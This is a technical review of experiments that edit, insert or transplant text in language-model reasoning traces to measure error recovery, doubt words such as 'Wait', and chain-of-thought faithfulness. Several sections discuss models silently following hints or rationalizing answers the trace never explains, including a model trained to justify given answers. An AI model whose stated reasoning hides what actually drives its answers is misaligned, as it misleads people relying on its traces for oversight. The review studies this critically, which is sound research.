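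The researchers tested the classifier on 400 sentences. A GPT model wrote 200 doubtful ones as variations on ten real examples. The researchers took the other 200 from traces and checked that they expressed no doubt. The classifier labeled 93.75% of the sentences correctly. It agreed with the majority of four human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

It caught 99.5% of the doubtful sentences but also flagged 12% of the others, which matters when doubt is rare. If the true share of doubtful sentences is d, the classifier will report

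0.995d + 0.12(1 − d)

This comes to 0.153 when d is only about 0.04, so most of the baseline could be false alarms. Two of the ten largest groups of "doubtful" sentences after edits look like plain mathematics, for example "If m = n, then gcd(m, n) = m." The rise after an edit is more trustworthy than the baseline, because false alarms alone are unlikely to produce a sudden peak that fades within five sentences.

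Doubt was slightly more common in traces that later reached the right answer. But models also express doubt when nothing is wrong. In the puzzle about the two-digit number, one inserted step correctly stated that putting a 5 in front adds 500, and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B responded with "Wait, actually, that's correct". Some of the doubt may be a reaction to unfamiliar text rather than to errors.

### Removing doubt by paraphrasing

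When Qwen2.5 reworded a trace up to the cut, the share of sentences expressing doubt fell to 0.068. It stayed low, at 0.076, in the text the original model wrote afterwards. Accuracy fell more consistently than after any other edit, including inserting false steps.

The traces also became shorter in most models. Von Recum and colleagues report that paraphrasing at the 10% mark shortened them by 59% to 61% in four out of five models. But their figures for all nine models show reductions of about 60% in only three models and 22% to 44% in four. In the other two, Llama-Nemotron-8B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the traces more than tripled in length.

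Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is an important recovery mechanism, but their paraphrasing changes much more than expressions of doubt. In their example, "Okay, so I need to solve this problem" becomes "To solve this problem, I need to find", and a "Hmm" disappears. The paraphrase, written by Qwen2.5, reads like the start of a short worked solution. A model that continues in this style may explore fewer approaches and check less, whether or not it expresses doubt. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states could distinguish paraphrased from unedited traces with up to 99.6% accuracy, so the paraphrasing does affect those states.

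Some paraphrases also changed the content. GPT-5.1 judged 93% of the sampled mathematics paraphrases and 92% of the logic ones to be equivalent to the originals. The rest could account for some of the lost accuracy. Deleting only the sentences that express doubt would be a cleaner test.

### Adding "Wait" after an edit

For the opposite test, von Recum and colleagues added "Wait" directly after each edit on the logic problems. The table shows the average change in majority robustness across the nine models, in percentage points, for each edit position.

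| Edit | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated opening | +20.5 | +10.9 | +8.0 | +6.6 | +6.7 |
| Wikipedia text | +3.2 | +2.0 | +1.5 | +2.4 | +1.4 |
| Paraphrase | +3.0 | +2.0 | +1.5 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Random characters | +2.2 | +1.5 | +0.6 | +1.4 | +0.7 |
| False fact | +1.1 | +0.5 | +0.9 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| Wrong step | +0.9 | +0.6 | +0.7 | +0.9 | +0.6 |
| Correct step | +0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.3 | +0.1 |

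Adding "Wait" makes little difference after a false step, partly because most of the models nearly always recover without it and often express doubt unprompted. It helps much more after an unrelated opening, which models tend to continue. Such openings disrupted EXAONE-Deep-32B the most in mathematics, and it also gained the most from an early "Wait", with an average gain of 10.9 points across all edits. QwQ-32B gained 0.3 points.

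Adding "Wait" after a paraphrase helps only a little. This is weak evidence against the idea that missing doubt explains the harm, since one word doesn't restore the doubt the model would have expressed in the rest of the trace. The experiment also has no control word, such as "So" or "Now", to show whether the gains come from doubt or from any interruption.

Yang and colleagues added "But wait, let me think again" to their unhelpful openings. Accuracy rose by 15 to 34 percentage points after incorrect and full-length misdirecting openings, and by 2 to 13 points after the other kinds. In the cases with the larger gains, accuracy still reached at most about half of what the models achieved without an inserted opening. These gains may come from the models reopening a solution that looked finished rather than finding the error in it.

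The two studies seem to disagree about off-topic text. "Wait" helped most on such text in one study, while the longer phrase helped relatively little on it in the other. This may be because only the traces in the logic experiment already contained some reasoning on the right problem that the model could return to.

### Banning the words

If a model needs words such as "Wait" to correct itself, banning them should lower its accuracy. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) proposed banning them to shorten reasoning. *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng, 2026) used a ban to test whether the words are necessary. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng set the probability of about 30 such words to zero throughout the trace. As a control, they did the same with other words that the models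 use about as often. The table shows accuracy in percent for two R1-Distill-Qwen models.

| Model and ban | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU-Pro | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, no ban | 28.0 | 7.7 | 15.1 | 78.6 |
| 1.5B, reflection words | 28.5 | 8.9 | 10.1 | 75.6 |
| 1.5B, control words | 27.5 | 8.2 | 10.0 | 74.4 |
| 7B, no ban | 63.7 | 38.7 | 21.6 | 91.2 |
| 7B, reflection words | 66.0 | 41.5 | 23.4 | 89.5 |
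| 7B, control words | 64.9 | 39.4 | 20.5 | 88.4 |

Banning the reflection words raised accuracy on the two general benchmarks and lowered it on GSM8K. The 1.5B model also lost 5 points on AIME, but banning the control words instead lowered its score by as much. These losses may therefore come from restricting the vocabulary, regardless of which words are banned.

The gains are also hard to attribute to less doubt. The list includes "I", "we" and "Let", which have little to do with doubt. Responses were also limited to 4,096 tokens, and traces on hard mathematics problems are often longer than that, so a ban that shortens them could raise accuracy just by letting more of them finish.

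The models also continued to check their work without the banned words. In one response, the 7B or 1.5B model wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding", reread the problem and changed its answer. Models can even correct errors without expressing any doubt. The checking may continue because banning a word doesn't remove the internal state that precedes it. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) found features in a model's internal state just before "wait" that make the word more or less likely. Changing these features led to different behavior, such as starting over or double-checking.

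Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, applied a ban from particular points in a trace. They took about 13,400 places where Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models had written one of nine words such as "wait", "maybe" or "check". From each place they drew eight continuations that began with the word and eight in which the model could use none of the nine. The effect of the word e at state s is the difference in the share of correct answers:

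ΔV(e) = V_e(s) − V_noEV(s)

Small models wrote these words often, but larger models benefited much more from them. This may be why Yu and colleagues' ban did so little harm to models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The benefit was greatest where the outcome was uncertain and at least some continuations already succeeded. Because the ban applied to the whole continuation, ΔV measures the effect of being able to use such words from that point on, not the effect of a single "wait".

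Lee and colleagues also inserted phrases such as "Wait, is that correct?" into traces that had ended in a wrong answer. These phrases can't supply a fact or method that the model is missing, and they brought modest gains. A relevant hint from a stronger model helped much more, while a hint for a different problem did little.

### Checks after the first answer

The tests so far mostly involve edited or failing traces. In an ordinary trace, much of the reflection comes after the model has found an answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues (*First Try Matters*, 2025) collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They had another model mark every place where a trace reaches a possible answer, and treated the text between consecutive answers as a reflection.

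More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with the right one. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where there would be more mistakes to correct.

The researchers then removed these checks from correct DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B traces. They cut each trace at one of the first six answers, closed the thinking tag and had the same model write its final answer, which differed from the answer at the cut in fewer than 0.5% of cases. But they had kept only traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times, so the test shows that later checks are unnecessary when the model is already right, not how often they correct a wrong answer. When Kang, Deng and colleagues stopped traces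 early without knowing whether the answer was right, the models used 24.5% fewer tokens and accuracy fell by up to 2.9%.

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for the more dramatic moments when a model abandons its approach midway. In models they trained themselves, this happened in about 6% of traces, and those traces were usually less accurate. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH-500, accuracy was 14.4% with such a shift and 32.7% without. Comparing attempts at the same problem reduces the gap from 18 points to about 8, so much of it arises because shifts are more common on hard problems. The rest doesn't show that shifts do harm, since a model may change its approach because the attempt is already failing.

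d'Aliberti and Ribeiro found that accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6% in a second attempt with the cue "Wait, we need to reconsider". The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right answers wrong. They didn't compare this with a second attempt without the cue, so the gain may come partly from trying again.

### Whether a check is decorative

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, tested individual steps in ordinary traces. They changed the numbers in a step by one to three, forced the model to answer immediately, and measured how much the probability of its original final answer changed. They did this once with the preceding steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The score is the average size of the two changes:

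score(s) = ½ ( |Δ intact| + |Δ altered| )

They call a step decorative if its score is at most 0.005, or half a percentage point. On MATH, nearly 60% of steps were decorative in Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% in Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% in Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these steps were calculations, but some were checks. In one trace, a model finds that the side of an octagon is 4.14 inches, writes "Wait, but let me compute" and gets 4.14 again. Every step of this check scored below 0.005.

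A check with a low score can still be useful. Once the answer is in the text, a check that confirms it changes little, but a different result might have led the model to revise its answer. Forcing the model to answer immediately prevents that revision. It also makes a sentence like "Wait" score too low, because such a sentence has no numbers to alter and can affect the answer only through what the model writes next.

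Zhao and colleagues also found stronger evidence that models sometimes ignore their checks. They altered the numbers in the earlier steps but left a correct check in place. In some cases, the model still gave the wrong answer that followed from the altered steps. Adjusting its internal state while it processed the check corrected at most about 51% of these cases.

Expressions of doubt are some evidence that the preceding step is wrong. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that 78.1% of steps were correct when the model followed them with a positive remark, 66.2% when the remark was uncertain and 45.6% when it was negative.

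These results are compatible with the high counterfactual importance of doubting sentences, because the studies cover different parts of the trace. The resampling experiments excluded text that came after the answer was nearly certain, while Kang, Deng and colleagues examined only the text after the first answer. *Oops, Wait* (2026) similarly divides the trace at the point where the probability of the answer jumps. A "wait" before the jump usually extends or reconsiders the reasoning, while one after it usually introduces a double-check.

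Even on hard problems, the effect of reflection varies greatly. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) tracked success rates on the 2025 AIME over repeated rounds of reflection. Some rounds raised the rate sharply, while others left it unchanged or lowered it.

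## Continuing a trace from another model or another prompt

Researchers can also move part of a reasoning trace elsewhere, such as into another model's trace or under a different version of the question. In these tests, many models lose track of problems they can reliably solve, and a stronger model's reasoning helps them little with problems they can't solve. The same technique can show how a hint affects an answer when the trace never mentions the hint, though researchers disagree about what those results mean.

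### Recovering from a distraction

Li and Goyal defined two tests. Recoverability is how often a model still reaches the right answer after misleading text interrupts its own correct trace. Guidability is how often it solves a problem beyond its ability when its trace starts with correct but unfinished reasoning from a stronger model. In both tests, the model M continues from a combined text:

(remainder, answer) ~ M(· | question, own text, inserted text)

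In the test of recoverability, the inserted text is the first fifth of the model's trace for another question, so a model that continues from it will solve the wrong problem. The insertion begins with "Wait. Let me think", which makes the switch look like the model's own decision to reconsider.

Benchmark scores don't predict recovery across the 15 models, which have 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The rank correlation between the two, calculated from the published scores, is about −0.21 on the mathematics problems that all the models could solve and about −0.40 for 14 models on coding problems. With so few models, neither correlation differs reliably from zero. QwQ-32B had the highest coding score (90.5%) but recovered in only 47.9% of cases, while Qwen3-1.7B scored 74.7% and recovered in 77.4%.

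The position of the distraction mattered more. Recovery in mathematics averaged 55.9% when the distraction came at the start, 76.7% when it came a fifth of the way through, and about 80% at later points. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, recovery rose from 21.0% at the start to 70.5% a fifth of the way through.

Traces usually begin by restating the question, and Li and Goyal suspected that this anchors the later reasoning. When they kept the first paragraph of the original trace, average recovery from distractions at the start rose to 84.5%. But recovery from distractions a fifth of the way through also rose, from 76.7% to 87.4%, even though the model's own text should already include that paragraph by then. Something other than the restatement may therefore have contributed.

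Recovery depended little on which model wrote the distraction. When Li and Goyal took distractions from other models, 14 of the 15 recovery scores changed by less than 5 points. Doubling the distraction's length from one fifth to two fifths of a trace lowered recovery by only about 4 points on the models' own problem sets.

### Using a stronger model's reasoning

To test guidability, Li and Goyal chose problems that a model had solved at most once in eight attempts. They started the model's trace with the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of a trace by DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B or QwQ-32B. They left out the model's own reasoning because it might already contain errors. The five strongest models had too few such problems, so the mathematics test covers the other ten. The table gives results for five of those ten, in percent.

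| Model | Solved, shared problems | Solved, the model's own set | Guiding text already contains the answer, own set |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 3.0 | 28.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.1 | 29.9 | 18.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8.7 | 35.0 | 21.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.0 | 19.7 | 12.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.2 | 22.5 | 11.2 |

No model solved more than 9.2% of the shared problems, which are hard for all ten. Scores on the models' own sets are higher, but much of the guiding text there already contains the answer, which the models sometimes discarded. When R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was given 80% of a guide's trace, the text contained the answer in 46.2% of cases, but the model answered correctly in only 43.0%.

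Guidance does seem to help a little. R1-Distill-Llama-8B was given problems that it had each solved at most once in eight attempts (12.5%) by itself. Continuing from the first 20% of a guide's trace, it solved 20.8% of them, although that text contained the answer in only 5.4% of cases. The exact gain is unclear, because new unguided attempts might also have gone somewhat better than the first eight.

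Li and Goyal checked whether the unfamiliar text was the obstacle by repeating the test on problems that the models always solved. All 15 models scored above 98%, so the guiding text does little or no harm on such problems. This doesn't show that the models can use the text, since they could have solved these problems without it.

On coding problems, the models solved 36% to 56% of their own sets. Li and Goyal also closed the thinking tag right after the guiding text, so that the model had to answer without further reasoning. After 80% of the guide's trace, three of the seven models did at least as well without further reasoning as with it. After 20%, further reasoning often helped, raising OpenThinker3-1.5B's success rate from 10.4% to 29.4%. These gains are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that models can't genuinely continue the guide's reasoning.

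*Reasoning that Travels* (2026) also found that models can build on partial traces. On AIME problems, models that had to answer immediately usually succeeded only once the partial trace contained the answer, while models that could continue reasoning often succeeded earlier. Problem selection may explain the contrast with Li and Goyal, who tested only problems that a model almost never solves. On easier problems, some of the success comes from the receiving model's own ability.

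### Swapping the model after an edit

Von Recum and colleagues tested whether a strong model can rescue a trace that a weak one began. One model wrote the first 30% of a trace, the researchers edited it, and the same model or a different one continued it. The table shows majority robustness in percent.

| Model that continued the trace | Begun by R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Begun by R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Begun by QwQ-32B |
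|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 65.3 | 67.5 | 67.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 90.8 | 94.0 | 93.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 97.1 | 98.4 | 99.3 |

The score is 31 to 32 points higher when QwQ-32B continues the trace instead of the 1.5B model. Changing the model that began the trace shifts the score by at most 3.2 points. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that robustness depends mainly on a model's overall capability.

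This seems to contradict the finding that benchmark strength doesn't predict recovery. But the swap test has only three models, and most of the variation comes from the smallest one, which often fails for reasons unrelated to the edit. The edits are also short. After the longer distractions in the recoverability test, R1-Distill-Llama-8B did slightly better than QwQ-32B.

The test also doesn't show that QwQ-32B can rescue a failing attempt, because the traces were correct up to the edit and all the models had solved the problems before. Its clearest result is that a model can continue another's reasoning almost as well as its own. By contrast, Silver and colleagues found that QwQ-32B-Preview recovered much less often from errors in another model's opening than from errors in its own. The three models in the swap test all write long, conversational traces, so the change of model may have been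 less noticeable.

Studies also differ in how they choose where to cut the trace. Von Recum and colleagues measure position in characters, so routine text counts as much as a decisive step of the same length. *Reasoning Relay* (2025) instead adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens and cuts where the sum reaches a set share of the total, such as 25% or 50%. Tokens to which the model assigns high probability therefore add little to the sum.

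Something similar happens when users of coding agents switch models partway through a task. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) compared giving the new model the full record of the work, a summary, or only the edited code. The value of continuing from the previous model's work depended on whether the switch was from a cheaper model to a stronger one or the reverse.

### Removing a hint but keeping the reasoning

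A hint in the prompt can change a model's answer even when the trace never mentions the hint. Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They sampled 100 answers with the hint and 100 without it, and selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

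They then moved each trace, one sentence at a time, to the same question without the hint, and drew 100 continuations at every point. If X is the hinted answer, this measures

h(i) = p(answer = X | question without hint, S₁, …, Sᵢ)

The new prompt doesn't contain the hint, so any increase over h(0), the rate with no transplanted text, must come from the transplanted text. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a post by the same researchers, illustrates this with a trace of 30 sentences. The model might give the hinted answer 10% of the time with none of them and 30% of the time with the first eight, so those eight sentences would account for 20 percentage points.

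In most of the traces, h rose gradually and didn't jump at any one sentence. The model without the hint didn't immediately backtrack when it continued from the biased text.

### What a rising curve shows

The rise alone doesn't show that the hint biased the reasoning, because Macar and colleagues selected traces that end in the hinted answer. Suppose the model writes a trace without any hint. Averaged over all the sentences it might write next, h doesn't change:

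E[h(i + 1) | S₁, …, Sᵢ] = h(i)

But h does change in individual traces. If 10 of 100 unhinted traces end in B, h starts at 10% in all of them, climbs to about 100% in those ten and falls to about 0% in the other 90. Someone who looked only at the ten would see a steady climb that no hint had caused.

One control would be to transplant unhinted traces that reached the same wrong answer and compare the curves. Another would be to transplant all hinted traces, whatever their answer. If the hint raises the share of B from 10% to 30%, the average curve should climb from 10% towards 30%, and where it climbs would show when the hint takes effect.

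*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) repeats the experiment with medical questions and has the same gap. It uses the same model and 40 traces that reached a suggested wrong answer without mentioning the suggestion. The prompt only asserted the answer in half the cases and gave a made-up clinical claim to support it in the other half. Linzmayer and Elhadad cut each trace every four sentences and drew 30 continuations.

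The probability of the wrong answer typically reached 50% about 35% of the way through the trace after a made-up claim, but not until 72% of the way through after a bare assertion. Linzmayer and Elhadad suggest that false evidence shapes the reasoning early, while an asserted answer takes effect near the end. They also point out that, without ordinary traces for comparison, the late rise could simply reflect how late the model usually commits to an answer.

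Some of the evidence that hints affect the text doesn't depend on selecting traces by their answer. Macar and colleagues found that "Wait" appears 30% less often when the model has a hint. According to *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, "alternatively" and "maybe" also become rarer, and a simple classifier can separate hinted from unhinted traces by word frequency with 65% to 75% accuracy. The researchers also compared token probabilities with and without the hint, and found that the sentences that most raised the probability of the hinted answer tended to be those the hint had made more likely.

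### Biased reasoning or justification

Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". In their view, the model really does work towards an answer, but the hint slightly biases its many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to backtrack. The hint might raise the chance of a sentence in favour of B from 5% to 10%, and such shifts add up over the trace.

The rival view is that the hint determines the answer at the start and the model then writes a justification for it. Macar and colleagues associate this view with *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025). That paper asked models separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. The models sometimes gave contradictory answers, each with superficially coherent reasoning.

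One of Macar and colleagues' arguments against this view is that hints fail to change the answer more than 80% of the time. But their transplants cover only questions where the hint often worked, and a model could ignore most hints yet settle on the answer immediately when it follows one. They acknowledge that their results partly reflect justification, since the hint encourages arguments for the hinted answer.

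The transplants can't distinguish between the two views. If a model chooses B at the start and writes only arguments for B, a model without the hint will still become more likely to answer B the more of that text it continues from. Fewer expressions of doubt would also fit either view.

In a comment on *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a reader objected that cutting a trace short often leaves the answer unchanged, so some of the text must serve no purpose. One of the researchers replied that a model may start with a likely answer and use the trace to check it, which is useful even if the check changes the answer in only 1% to 10% of similar problems.

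One relevant measurement is how much of the hint's effect bypasses the text. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, compared complete traces written with and without a hint, and calculated two effects on the probability of the hinted answer:

direct effect = p(X | hint, unhinted trace) − p(X | no hint, unhinted trace)

effect through the text = p(X | no hint, hinted trace) − p(X | no hint, unhinted trace)

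In three small non-reasoning models, a professor's suggestion affected the answer through the chain of thought on every dataset, and this effect was often similar in size to the suggestion's direct effect on the answer. The direct effect was usually larger when metadata in the prompt gave the answer, but the effect through the chain of thought was larger when black squares marked the suggested option.

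By contrast, the traces that the reasoning model Qwen3-32B wrote when given metadata hints made the hinted answer less likely.

A large direct effect shows that the model can get from the hint to the answer without the biased text, as the justification view requires. An effect through the text is compatible with both views, especially since a complete trace may state its conclusion. The judge model that Zaman and Srivastava used also found only 31% of the traces that mentioned the hint, so some of the traces it labeled silent probably did mention it.

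Evidence that the answer was fixed before the model began to reason would favour the justification view. Researchers could make the hinted model answer immediately and see whether it chooses B as often as it does after a full trace. They could also examine its internal states. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) describes classifiers that identify the hinted option from a model's internal state at the end of the trace, with more than 86% accuracy for Qwen and Gemma models, even when the trace doesn't mention the hint. But the classifiers also work when the model gives a different answer, so a model can represent the hint without choosing the hinted option.

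A more direct test would be to edit the trace while leaving the hint in the prompt. If the trace's argument for B rests on a false claim, the experimenter could replace that claim with the correct one. A model that is reasoning, though with a bias, should then often move away from B, while a model that is defending a fixed choice should find another argument for B.

The result would be easier to interpret with a model known to justify an answer it has been given. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes such a model, whose training prompts contained the correct answer and asked for plausible reasoning to support it. An ordinary comparison model was trained on the same traces, so the two might write very similar text and differ only in how they respond when someone changes it.

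## How often the final answer follows the altered reasoning

Most of the experiments so far count right answers. Other studies check whether the answer changes along with the reasoning, and their results range from almost never to always. Much of this range comes from which tasks they use and how much text they alter. The studies also differ in how they score a model that detects the error and rejects it.

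### Mistakes in short reasoning

Two of the standard tests come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers wanted to know whether a model's reasoning is post-hoc, meaning the model produces it when the answer is already certain. Their main model was a 175-billion-parameter assistant that predates reasoning models and wrote only four sentences of reasoning on average. They collected 100 samples for each multiple-choice question.

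The first test cut the reasoning short after each sentence and asked for the answer. In the second, another model put a mistake into one sentence, and the assistant wrote the rest of the reasoning before answering. One question states that 30% of a population own a TV and that 24% of those own at least four, so the right answer is 7.2%. When the mistaken sentence changed 24% to 20%, the assistant followed the mistake and calculated 6%, but that wasn't among the options, and it chose 4.67% instead.

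Each test's score is roughly the share of answers that change, averaged over all positions of the cut or the mistake. The last two columns give accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Score, cut short | Score, mistake added | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
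| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The assistant's answers depended heavily on its written reasoning for algebra and very little for easy science questions. This dependence could be high even where reasoning barely improved accuracy. On LogiQA, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, but dependence was the second highest of all the tasks.

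The scores for cutting the reasoning short are low partly because the assistant's high accuracy limits them. On ARC Easy, it is right 96% of the time with or without reasoning. The two answers can differ only if at least one is wrong, which happens in at most 4% + 4% = 8% of cases. Adding a mistake has no such limit, since it could make any right answer wrong. Adding one changed the answer only about 7% of the time, which is therefore better evidence that the reasoning had little effect, even though up to a fifth of the mistakes may not have been plausible.

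The high scores may be somewhat inflated, because Lanham and colleagues compared each new answer with the original one rather than with fresh continuations of the unedited text. On AQuA, where the assistant is wrong more often than right, two continuations from the same point would often reach different answers even without an edit.

To study model size, Lanham and colleagues used a simpler measure, how often a model's answer differs with and without reasoning. On seven of the eight datasets, reasoning changed the answer more often for a model with 13 billion parameters than for one with 175 billion. In a separate test on sums, reasoning changed the answer less often for larger models and for easier sums. Lanham and colleagues conclude that larger models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks. But larger models are right more often without reasoning, so fewer of their answers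 can change. Repeating the test with added mistakes at every model size would have avoided this problem, but they didn't do this.

### Changing only the result

An experimenter can also leave the reasoning steps intact and change only their results. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) took correct traces by DeepSeek-R1 and changed one or more digits in the results at the end of its calculations. They gave five reasoning models the question and the altered trace, introduced by "Below is your previous thought." The trace is in the prompt and the model starts a new one, so this isn't prefilling.

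Their score compares the number of altered digits, D, with the number of these that the model adopts, A:

r = D / (2D − A)

With one altered digit, r is 0.5 if the model resists, 1 if it adopts the digit, and 2 if it garbles further digits. If no answers have further garbled digits, an average score of R means that a fraction 2R − 1 of them adopted the altered result. The table gives these fractions as percentages for word problems with one altered digit. In the last column, the experimenters also made the model begin its answer by rejecting its earlier thinking.

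| Model | No warning | Told the reasoning may be wrong | Told it is wrong | Told it is wrong, with forced opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | 67 | 67 | 0 |
| Kimi k1.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |
| Doubao | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |
| OpenAI o1 | 33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

These percentages come from just six problems, and R1 gave no final answer on three of them. The difference between all and none is still striking, but o3-mini's rise after a warning could easily be due to chance.

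The models also solved long additions and multiplications with one to six altered digits. Without a warning, R1 scored 0.83 on addition and 0.75 on multiplication. If R1 always adopted either all the altered digits or none, these scores mean it adopted them in about two thirds of the additions and half of the multiplications. o3-mini scored 0.58 on addition and 0.75 on multiplication. Models generally resisted the alterations better when more digits were wrong.

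In one multiplication, R1 wrote out a series of correct partial sums and then added 38,697,082 to 159,973,350,017,180. These steps lead to the right answer, but R1 gave the total as 159,973,389,714,262, which is exactly one million too high and matches the altered trace.

R1 also spent much less time on problems when it had the altered trace. On three word problems, its reasoning time fell from 74–150 seconds to 14–18 seconds, while o3-mini, which adopted none of the altered results, took longer. R1 probably checked the altered result quickly instead of working out the answer again.

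Cui and colleagues also changed the steps, to see whether the steps or the result matters more. On addition problems with an altered result, the average score was 0.875. It fell to 0.75 when they inserted irrelevant steps about angles or deleted the model's verification, and to 0.5 when they deleted its self-reflection. They conclude that the result affects the answer more than the structure of the reasoning does. However, every trace in this comparison contained an altered result, so the experiment shows only that changing the steps doesn't make a wrong result more persuasive. It didn't test the same changes on traces with the right result.

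The wrong numbers that Liao and colleagues put into finished write-ups also suggest that a finished result has a strong pull.

### A complete argument for a wrong answer

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) inserted a whole flawed argument at the start of the trace. Von Recum and colleagues inserted only a single wrong next step, and most models recovered from it. OpenAI's o3 wrote the RFEval arguments, with instructions to restate the problem, make a subtle error such as a miscalculation or a misreading, and continue confidently towards a wrong answer, stopping just before stating it.

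GPT-5 then checked whether each argument was misleading, coherent and subtle, and whether it supported only one wrong option. This check removed 1,313 of the 8,499 arguments, leaving 7,186. Twelve open-weight models, ranging from 7 to 120 billion parameters, each wrote one continuation per argument at a temperature of zero.

In one problem, the model must count the abelian groups of order 16 in which four copies of any element sum to zero. The correct answer is 3, but the inserted argument wrongly excludes the group in which two copies of any element already sum to zero. After this insertion, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B wrote only that the answer should therefore be 2, closed its trace and repeated the error in its explanation.

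#### The definition of faithfulness

Han, Lee and Do use o3 to identify the conclusion of each part of an output: the reasoning, any explanation after the thinking tag, and the final answer. They call an output consistent if each part has the same conclusion as the part before it, or explicitly points out a flaw that justifies the change. After an edit, they count the inserted argument as the first part.

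A case is faithful if it passes three tests:

faithful = (original output is consistent) and (edited output is consistent) and (the edit had an influence)

An edit counts as influencing the model if the conclusion of the model's reasoning or its final answer differs from the original. The analysis includes only cases where the inserted argument contradicts the model's original reasoning, since otherwise following it would change nothing.

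A model passes all three tests if it builds on the flawed argument and gives the matching wrong answer, but it fails the third if it points out the flaw and returns to its original answer. In one example, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B first finds that the shortest distance in a geometry problem is 4. The inserted argument leads to 16, but the model writes that the question asks for the distance, not its square, and answers 4 again. Under the formula, this response counts as unfaithful, even though its text explains why the answer is 4.

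Han and colleagues also give an example of faithful reasoning in which the model explicitly corrects an inserted claim. In a question about police confessions, Magistral-Small rejects the inserted claim that a confession made outside custody is inadmissible, and chooses the option about involuntary statements. Their formula counts this as faithful only if Magistral had reached a different conclusion or answer without the edit.

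#### Following, stated corrections and silent ones

Across all models and tasks, 50.3% of cases were faithful. Han and colleagues don't report how often the model followed the altered reasoning, corrected it and said so, or corrected it without saying so, but their breakdown of the failures allows an estimate.

If a case fails only the influence test, it is a stated correction: both outputs are consistent, so the model must have identified the flaw and returned from the inserted conclusion to its original one. If the model returns without identifying the flaw, the case fails both the influence and consistency tests. The estimate below assumes that the breakdown counts these silent returns as inconsistent, which the paper doesn't specify. The figures are percentages of all included cases.

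| Model | Faithful (mostly following) | Inconsistent after the edit (includes silent corrections) | No influence (stated corrections) | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 73 | 15 | 10 | 1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 64 | 25 | 7 | 4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61 | 28 | 2 | 9 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 46 | 15 | 37 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 28 | 46 | 26 | 0 |
| Magistral-Small | 26 | 15 | 55 | 4 |

Magistral-Small and gpt-oss-120b have almost the same faithfulness score, but by this estimate Magistral openly corrected the argument about twice as often, while gpt-oss departed from it without explanation three times as often. This difference, which the overall score doesn't show, gives someone relying on the traces good reason to prefer Magistral.

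The distilled R1 models followed the inserted argument most of the time and seldom corrected it openly. After a single wrong step, a model can return to its own correct reasoning, but here it had none. The argument was also nearly complete, and the models often just finished it. On logic problems, Qwen3-32B wrote an average of 1,608 tokens without the inserted argument and 47 after it.

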